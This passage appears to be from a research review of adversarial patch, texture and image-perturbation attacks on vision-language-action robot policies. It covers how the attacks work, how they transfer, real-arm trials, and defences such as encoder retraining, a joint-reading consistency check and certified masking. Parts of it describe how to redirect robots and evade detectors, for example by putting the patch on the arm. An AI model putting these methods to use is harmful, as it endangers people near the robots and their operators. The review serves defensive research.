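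Before each update of the patch, UPA-RFAS also adds a faint perturbation to the image that weakens the patch's effect, to train the patch against a more resistant model. One additional loss shifts the model's attention from the instruction's words to the patch, and another makes the patch's features resemble chosen phrases instead of the user's instruction.

*One Patch, Many Policies* targets the output end of the network. FastWAM predicts 32 actions at a time, and the attack maximises the change in the 32 internal vectors from which the policy computes them. One version measures the distance between the clean and attacked vectors relative to the clean vectors' length. The other measures only the change in direction, so doubling every vector would count as no change. During optimisation, the software draws the patch in both camera views with the right perspective and hides any part that an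 object or the arm would cover.

### An equal comparison

Liu and colleagues also recomputed earlier attacks on FastWAM, with the same training data, patch size and placement as their own. They then tried every patch on four other policies. The table gives average success rates over the four suites, in per cent, from 400 rollouts each:

| Policy | No patch | Random | UPA-RFAS | DRIFT | Relative distance | Direction only |
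|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source) | 95.5 | 62.3 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 81.0 | 56.0 | 41.8 | 36.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 74.5 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 66.3 | 55.3 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 49.0 | 34.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 |

UPA-RFAS beats random pixels on all four new policies, by 11 to 27 points. But DRIFT, which was not designed to transfer, beats UPA-RFAS by another 11 to 30 points. A poor reimplementation probably doesn't explain this gap, since the papers on UPA-RFAS and *One Patch, Many Policies* share two authors. *Hidden in Plain Sight* also found UPA-RFAS weak. In its tests, UPA-RFAS made π0-FAST fail in 26.0% of rollouts, compared with 20.8% for an ordinary picture of the same size and 14.5% with no patch.

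The two new patches clearly outperform DRIFT on LaWAM and π0. On Cosmos Policy and OpenVLA-OFT, the gaps of four to six points could be due to chance, especially since each method was tested with only one patch.

DRIFT's column is the most surprising, because its relative ASR on π0 is 63% here, compared with 24.7% in Tae and Lee's own transfer test. The source model is different, and the patch is now much larger and visible to both cameras. How well an attack transfers may therefore depend as much on the patch's size and position as on its objective.

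A patch's position affects how much harm it does. When Liu and colleagues moved the relative-distance patch to one of three fixed spots on the table, π0's success rate rose from 24% to between 50% and 77%. In their 2026 study of partly observed trajectories, Wang and colleagues found that a patch placed by attention did more harm on LIBERO-Goal than one placed at random.

An attacker can choose which object the robot fails to handle by placing the patch under it. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object. The robot completed 10 of 300 rollouts with one version and 7 with the other, but in 87% and 90% of the failures it had handled the first object correctly. They did not repeat this test with a random patch, so some of the effect may come from having an unfamiliar square under the object.

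### Tex3D: painting the object itself

In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the surface colours of the object that the robot handles. Such a texture turns with the object and stays visible from many angles, but it is harder to optimise because LIBERO's simulator, MuJoCo, gives no gradient from the rendered image back to an object's colours.

Their solution uses two renderers at once. MuJoCo draws the whole scene, and Nvdiffrast, a renderer that does supply gradients, draws the object again with the same pose, camera and lighting. With a mask m that is 1 where the object is visible, the policy receives

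m × (object from Nvdiffrast) + (1 − m) × (scene from MuJoCo).

The gradient can now run from the policy's action back through the image to the texture. It still does not pass through the physics.

The textures work best when the two renderers match closely. The finished textures made OpenVLA fail in 88.1% of rollouts on average, but in only 76.8% without lighting alignment and 65.8% without geometry alignment. Using both renderers on an unaltered object changed OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 points.

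Two other choices help the texture work over a whole rollout. The attack sets a colour at each corner of the object's mesh and blends between corners, which rules out fine patterns that might suit only one model. It also gives more weight to frames where the scene changes quickly. In one example, grasping had a weight of 0.90 and the start of the task 0.20. When all frames had equal weight, the failure rate was 82.1%.

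These textures transfer much better than DRIFT's patches. Averaged over the four suites, a texture computed on π0 made π0.5 fail in 54.8% of rollouts, compared with 69.3% for one computed on π0.5 itself. A texture computed on π0.5 made π0 fail in 60.6%. Textures computed on OpenVLA, which has a different action output, made π0 fail in 39.7% of rollouts and π0.5 in 32.1%. Random noise on the object made π0 fail in only 10.7% and π0.5 in 7.4%, so the object's odd appearance alone doesn't explain the failures.

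Chen and colleagues suggest that the smooth colours help the textures transfer. Their transfer tests do not isolate the effect of smoothness, and the textures also differ from DRIFT's patches in size, position and objective.

### Trials on real robots

Few studies have tested their attacks on a physical arm with reported counts:

| Study | Robot | Printed attack | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
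| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | UR10e | patch | 100 | over 43% failed |
| Huang and colleagues, TRAP | robot arm | patch | 15 | attacker's task completed in 5 |
| Ye and colleagues, fixed targets | SO-101 | patch | 15 | attacker's task completed in 4 |
| Ye and colleagues, TRACO | SO-101 | patch | 15 | attacker's task completed in 8 |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | Franka | natural-looking patch | demonstration, no count | arm stopped while the patch was in view |
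| Chen and colleagues | Franka | 3D-printed object | 100 per task | 66.8% to 67.6% failed |

In the 2024 study, Wang and colleagues filmed the robot arm with one fixed webcam and tested a UADA patch on three kinds of task. They did not report results for a printed random patch. In simulation, random patches raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 5 percentage points in one study and 21 in another, so some of the real-robot failures may have occurred because the patch blocked part of the camera's view.

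Random pixels almost never redirect a robot, so a random patch matters less as a control in tests of redirection. Ye and colleagues put a patch on a wall to try to make the SO-101 pick up a watch when asked to pick up a toy bee. Without a patch, the policy picked up the bee in all 15 trials, and it picked up the watch in 14 of 15 when asked for it. The trials show that a printed patch can redirect a robot, but there are too few of them to rank the two methods.

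*Hidden in Plain Sight* presents DURA, an attack that uses patches meant to look like ordinary pictures. The attacker adds noise to a normal picture, then uses an image generator to remove the noise over 200 steps. After each step, the attacker adjusts the picture to push the policy towards the chosen action. Mixing in 20% of the undisturbed picture before each step keeps the result looking natural. When the attacker had access to the weights, these patches made OpenVLA fail in every simulated rollout, while an unaltered picture led to failure in 39.5% of rollouts.

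In the test on a real arm, the task was to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when someone held the printed patch in view, carried on when they took it away, and stopped again when they brought it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stops in that run, but it doesn't show how often the attack works. Holding an ordinary printed picture in the same place would show whether the arm was reacting to the optimised pattern or just to something new in its view.

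The paper's results headed "Physical" come from simulated rollouts with patches built on real recordings, as in the 2024 study, and not from this arm.

*One Patch, Many Policies* also reports that its printed patches disrupted a real robot, but leaves the detailed results to its supplement.

### What simulated results predict

A simulated failure rate near 100% is a poor predictor of how often a printed patch will make a real robot fail. The failure rate for the 2024 patches fell from 100% in simulation to a little over 43% when they were printed. Chen and colleagues tested the same kind of patch on their Franka arm and got failure rates of 40.8% to 50.8%, or 49.8% to 56.6% when they optimised it over random transformations. The two groups used different arms, and both found that about half the attempts failed. The Franka figures may include failures that the patch didn't cause, because Chen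 and colleagues' main results give no failure rate for unaltered objects.

Simulation can even rank two attacks in the wrong order. With LIBERO's usual camera and objects, flat patches made every rollout fail, while textures made 88.1% fail, but the textures worked better on the real arm. The same reversal had already appeared in simulation when the geometry changed. The failure rate for flat patches dropped to 67.4% with a different camera angle and 63.4% with rotated objects, while the rate for textures stayed above 80%. Varying the camera and objects in simulation is therefore an easy and useful check before printing anything.

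Perturbations do not always lose effectiveness on real robots. On LIBERO, TRACO's patches redirected the simulated GR00T policy in 48.0% of rollouts on new layouts, close to the 53.3% on the real SO-101 arm. Ye and colleagues corrected for the camera's angle and the printed colours in the real test, which probably helped. That test used one scene and 15 trials, so the close match could also be luck.

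### Why global perturbations need the camera feed

A printed object cannot produce a global perturbation, because it covers only part of the view and shifts in the image when it or the camera moves. A typical limit of 8/255 is also only about 3% of the colour range, and printing or a change in lighting can easily alter colours by more. Ye and colleagues therefore treat their global perturbations as purely digital.

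The attacker therefore needs access to the camera feed. Someone with that access could replace the images altogether, so keeping the changes small is useful mainly if people or software are checking the feed.

Altering the camera feed directly also avoids the problems of printing, lighting and viewing angle. Results for global perturbations might therefore carry over to real robots better than results for patches, but none of the trials above tested a global perturbation. An experimenter could test one by computing it on recordings from a real robot and adding it to that robot's live images.

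## Defences and how they are tested

A defence can filter the image before the policy receives it, retrain the visual encoder so that a patch disturbs the features less, retrain more of the policy, or compare the camera image with the robot's joint readings. Several of these defences restore much of the lost success against patches that an attacker computed for the undefended policy, but they can do much worse when the attacker computes a new patch to get past the defence.

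### Filtering the image

The simplest filters discard detail. A filter that keeps only eight levels per colour rounds both 112 and 120 to 109, so it removes a perturbation of 8/255 that changes 112 to 120. But it rounds 128 to 146, so a change of 8, from 120 to 128, becomes a change of 37. A patch can change a pixel from 40 to 200, and most of that change remains after rounding.

Wang and colleagues tried four existing filters against their 2024 patches. The methods they cite include JPEG compression, reducing the number of colours, and adding noise before rounding each colour. The patches got past most of the filters.

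Other methods try to detect the attack. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* tested five that use only visual information. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results on OpenVLA, averaged over the LIBERO suites:

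| Method | What it looks for | Seven optimised patches | Picture of a second arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kNN | features far from those of clean images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.78 |
| Feature squeezing | predictions that change when the image is simplified | 0.90–0.93 | 0.53 |
| ARMOR | unusual attention | 0.83–0.96 | 0.51 |
| Jedi | unusually irregular regions | 0.93–0.98 | 0.50 |
| LGS | sharp local changes in colour | 0.38–0.93 | 0.50 |

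The last column covers an attack that adds a natural-looking robot arm to the image. The attack cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 1% and 7%, but it produces few of the odd pixels that most of these methods try to detect.

### Retraining the visual encoder

Xu and colleagues, who developed the EDPA feature attack, also proposed a defence that changes only the visual encoder. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the retrained one, o a clean image and o′ the same image with a patch, training minimises

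½ × ‖E(o) − E₀(o)‖² + ½ × ‖E(o′) − E₀(o)‖².

The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, so the backbone can use them without retraining. The second term pulls the features of patched images towards those of clean images. The patch keeps changing during training and restarts from random pixels every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder does not merely learn to ignore one pattern.

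The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates on LIBERO, in per cent. Training used only EDPA patches, so the results for UPA and UADA, two of the attacks on action tokens, show how well the defence works against attacks not used in training.

| Image | Average before | Spatial after | Object after | Goal after | Long after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25.3 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 22.8 | 49.0 | 26.8 |
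| Random patch | 46.7 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 | 50.2 | 27.2 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 46.6 | 43.9 | 68.3 | 86.7 | 61.4 |
| EDPA | 100 | 39.4 | 58.6 | 73.9 | 91.2 | 65.8 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 91.6 | 97.4 | 78.3 |

The defence removes almost all the harm from a random patch but lowers performance on clean images by 1.5 points. It is much less effective against optimised patches, especially on the long tasks. It also protects against the two unfamiliar attacks, and UPA even causes fewer failures than EDPA.

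*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same defence against AGSD, an attack that disrupts the policy's attention. OpenVLA succeeded in only 2.8% of Goal rollouts and 1.0% of Long ones. When the encoder was instead fine-tuned with SARF, which corrects disrupted attention, OpenVLA succeeded in 73.0% and 43.2%. SARF also protected better against EDPA.

### Reusing a defence on other tasks

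Fine-tuning an encoder against attacks takes 50,000 steps in these experiments, and a developer may have to repeat it for every new task. To reuse the result, Zhang and colleagues subtract the encoder's weights before the defence training from its weights afterwards, and add the difference, Δ, to the encoder of a policy trained for another task. The two encoders must have the same architecture and have started from the same weights.

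A developer with updates from several tasks could average them, but the average is shorter than the originals if they point in different directions. For two updates (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), with a length of only 0.71. Zhang and colleagues therefore stretch the average back to the mean length of the originals:

new update = average update × (mean length of the updates / length of the average).

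In their example, the result is about 35% longer than the plain average because the updates from LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object are almost at right angles to each other.

The test used OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA patches in both camera views. On LIBERO-Goal, the update from Spatial alone raised success under attack from 22.2% to 87.2%. The plain average of the Spatial and Object updates reached only 76.6%, but the stretched average reached 95.4% and left clean success unchanged at 97.2%. Stretching further, to double the average, lowered success under attack to 74.2% and clean success to 86.4%.

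The results on a real robot are more modest. A π0 policy controlled a PiPER arm in four tasks, with 100 trials per task and condition. Average success was 68.0% without an attack and 20.3% with printed EDPA patches. Updates learned on two other tasks raised success under attack to 45.8%, while defence training on the task itself raised it to 48.5%. The difference between the two could be due to chance. The published results do not include the defended policies' success rate without an attack on this arm, so it is unknown whether the defence lowers it.

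### Retraining more than the encoder

RobustVLA (Guo et al., ICLR 2026) trains the policy to cope with disturbances in its inputs and actions. During training, it adds the noise to the actions that most increases the policy's flow-matching error. It also trains the policy to give the same actions when the image or instruction changes but the task does not. An algorithm tracks which disturbances currently do the most harm and selects them more often.

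This covers a much wider range of problems than training against patches. However, none of the 17 test disturbances used gradients, so the results are weak evidence of protection against white-box attacks.

### Checking the camera against the joints

A patch can change where a policy perceives the arm, but it cannot change the readings from the arm's joints. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a defence could use the arm's physical structure to reject implausible images. The visual-proprioceptive consistency paper turns a similar idea into a working check:

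1. The software uses the joint readings, the 3D shape of the wrist and gripper, and the camera's calibration to calculate which image tiles should show the robot.
2. It compares each tile's features with typical robot features and typical background features, both taken from clean training images. This gives each tile a weight wₖ, and the weights add up to 1.
3. It calculates the discrepancy √(w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + …), where dₖ is the distance from tile k to the nearest tile that should show the robot.
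4. If the discrepancy is too large, it uses gradients to find the tiles outside the robot's expected position that contribute most. It hides them from the encoder's attention, one after another, until the discrepancy is small enough or it reaches a limit.

If 95% of the weight is on the arm and 5% is four tiles away, the discrepancy is about 0.9 tiles. If 60% of the weight is on a patch eight tiles away, the discrepancy is 6.2 tiles.

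On OpenVLA, the check had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for each of the seven optimised patches and 0.97 for the picture of a second arm. The developers set the alarm threshold without attack data. At that threshold, the check caught 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean ones. On π0, it caught 93.8% and raised false alarms on 0.9%.

The defence also restored most of the lost performance. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, OpenVLA's success rate under attack was 60% to 65% with the defence, depending on the attack, and at most 5% without it. When there was no attack, the success rate was 68% with or without the defence. On a real WidowX arm, a UPA patch reduced successes from 19 out of 20 to 5 out of 20, and the defence raised them to 16.

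The check might still miss a patch on the arm itself, like the one in VLA-Fool that made every OpenVLA rollout fail, because robot-like features in the robot's expected position add nothing to the discrepancy and the software never hides tiles there. In the experiment that varied the patch's position, the patches were at least one tile away from that area. The paper acknowledges that the check might also miss an attack that changes how the policy perceives an object but not how it perceives the robot.

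The check also needs an accurate camera calibration. Turning the camera by 5° produced discrepancies that separated shifted views from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The check can therefore help detect that someone has knocked the camera, but an accidental knock can also cause a false alarm for an attack.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can stop an attack without removing the weakness behind it. For example, when a defence rounds an image's colours, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Harmful images still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

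*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recent defences for image classifiers. Seven of them relied on hiding useful gradients from the attacker. Attacks designed for each defence broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. A fair test therefore gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and lets them optimise a new perturbation against it.

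For a retrained encoder, this is easy, because the attacker can simply run the original attack again on the new weights. Zhang and colleagues did this with the same 50,000 steps as before. The table shows OpenVLA-OFT's success rates, in per cent, with patches computed before and after the defence:

| Encoder | Goal, old patches | Goal, new patches | Long, old patches | Long, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
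| Original | 22.2 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Plain average of two updates | 76.6 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 28.6 |
| Stretched average | 95.4 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the suite itself | 96.2 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

On LIBERO-Long, new patches removed more than half of the gain from fine-tuning on the suite itself. The defended policies still did much better than the original, so the training provides some protection. But both sets of patches came from EDPA, the attack used in the defence training. New patches from a different attack could do more harm, as the AGSD results suggest.

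The 45.8% on the real arm is probably optimistic for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues compute patches against the undefended policy unless they state otherwise, and they don't say they recomputed the printed patches against the defended one.

The joint-reading check was tested against two informed attackers, both using UADA on OpenVLA in LIBERO-Spatial. One tried to preserve the robot's features, and the other added the discrepancy measured by the check to the attack's loss. In both cases, patches optimised with little weight on evading the check remained harmful but detectable, while those optimised with a lot of weight on it did little more harm than random pixels. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one attack and one suite. An attacker could also place the patch on the arm, where the check is weakest.

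### Guarantees instead of tests

Testing can never rule out a stronger attack, so some researchers look for defences with a mathematical guarantee. Randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tighter guarantee than earlier work in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), gives one for classifiers. It runs the network on many copies of the image with different Gaussian noise and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p₁ and every other answer has at most p₂, then no perturbation shorter than

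R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can change it, as *Position* (2025) sets out. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the same function that converts an error rate in noise into a distance. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the certified radius R is 0.23, far less than the length of about 12 for a change of 8/255 at every pixel value.

Even a perfect guarantee for one action would not directly cover a whole rollout. The certificate applies to one image, and the robot's next image depends on its last action, so every later image needs its own certificate. If each of 100 queries in a rollout independently had a 99% chance of being certified, all 100 would be certified in only about 37% of rollouts. A certified action can also be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the attacker cannot change it.

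Smoothing can also reduce a policy's task success. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) applied it to policies that plan routes for several agents. With σ = 0.1, clean success fell to about 65%, so the study recommends using the policies without smoothing, although the certificate then no longer applies.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) developed a guarantee for robot arms against patches, rather than against small changes across the whole image. The defence hides one square of the image at a time, with enough overlap between positions that at least one square completely covers any patch up to a chosen size. Squares 75 pixels wide, moved in steps of 38 pixels, cover any patch up to 75 − 38 + 1 = 38 pixels a side.

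For each query, the software hides one square of the image and computes an action. Keeping that square hidden, it then hides a second square at every position in turn and computes an action each time. One of these second squares must cover the patch, so one of the actions comes from an image that contains none of the attacker's pixels. If the first action is within a set tolerance of all the others, it must be close to this clean one, and the robot can execute it with a certificate. If no position of the first square passes this test, the robot executes the action with the smallest disagreement, without a certificate.

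A rollout counts as certified only if every query passes. The certificate then guarantees that each action was close to one computed without the patch, but not that the task succeeds. Lu and colleagues state separately that task success also requires that staying this close to the clean actions always be enough to finish the task, which the certificate does not establish.

These are the average success rates over the four LIBERO suites, in per cent:

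| Policy | Patch, all successes | Patch, certified successes | Object texture, all successes | Object texture, certified successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

Lu and colleagues measured the certified rates on rollouts under the attacks they tried. A different patch could make more queries fail the agreement test, so the 94.0% is not a lower limit on success under every possible patch. It is also surprisingly high, because they set the tolerance so that only about half of clean rollouts should pass at every query.

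On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch and 4 of 10 with one. The defence raised the number of successes with a patch to 6 of 10, and 3 of those successes had a certificate. With so few trials, the gain could easily be due to chance.

### What robustness costs

The defences differ greatly in how much they slow the robot down. Retrained weights add no delay. The joint-reading check needs little extra computation on a clean image, but after an alarm it computes gradients on 16 noisy copies and may rerun the encoder several times. The paper describes the check as lightweight but gives no timings. CertVLA is by far the slowest. With the 64 mask positions that Lu and colleagues used in one experiment, even a query that passes at the first attempt takes 66 runs of the policy. These would take 11 seconds if run one after another at OpenVLA's usual speed.

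Most of these defences only slightly reduce a policy's success on LIBERO when there is no attack, but the benchmark doesn't always measure what the policy has lost. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) gives an example from training SmolVLA to withstand coloured spotlights. An optimised spotlight cut the normal policy's success to zero on three LIBERO suites. Training on images with random changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness seemed to solve the problem. On LIBERO-Spatial, the new policy succeeded in 78.8% of rollouts under the spotlight and 79.4% without it.

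When all colour was removed from the test images, the normal policy's success on Spatial fell from 81.2% to zero, but the new policy still succeeded in 80.1% of rollouts. The new policy had learned to do without colour. This barely lowered its score on LIBERO, because few LIBERO tasks require telling identical shapes apart by colour.

When a real robot arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball under normal light, its success rate was 78.8% after ordinary training and 48.8% after training with the varied colours. About 90% of the failures involved the wrong ball, so the robot was choosing between them almost at random. Watanabe and colleagues had kept SmolVLA's visual encoder fixed during training, so its features probably still contained information about colour, and the rest of the policy had learned to ignore it.

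Varying everything except hue during training remedied this. The policy then succeeded in 95.0% of trials under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. The same change made much less difference on π0.5, which already confused the colours after ordinary training and succeeded in only 47.5% of trials. Its success rate was 40.0% after training with varied hues and 51.3% after training with hue unchanged. Each rate comes from 80 trials, so these differences could be due to chance.
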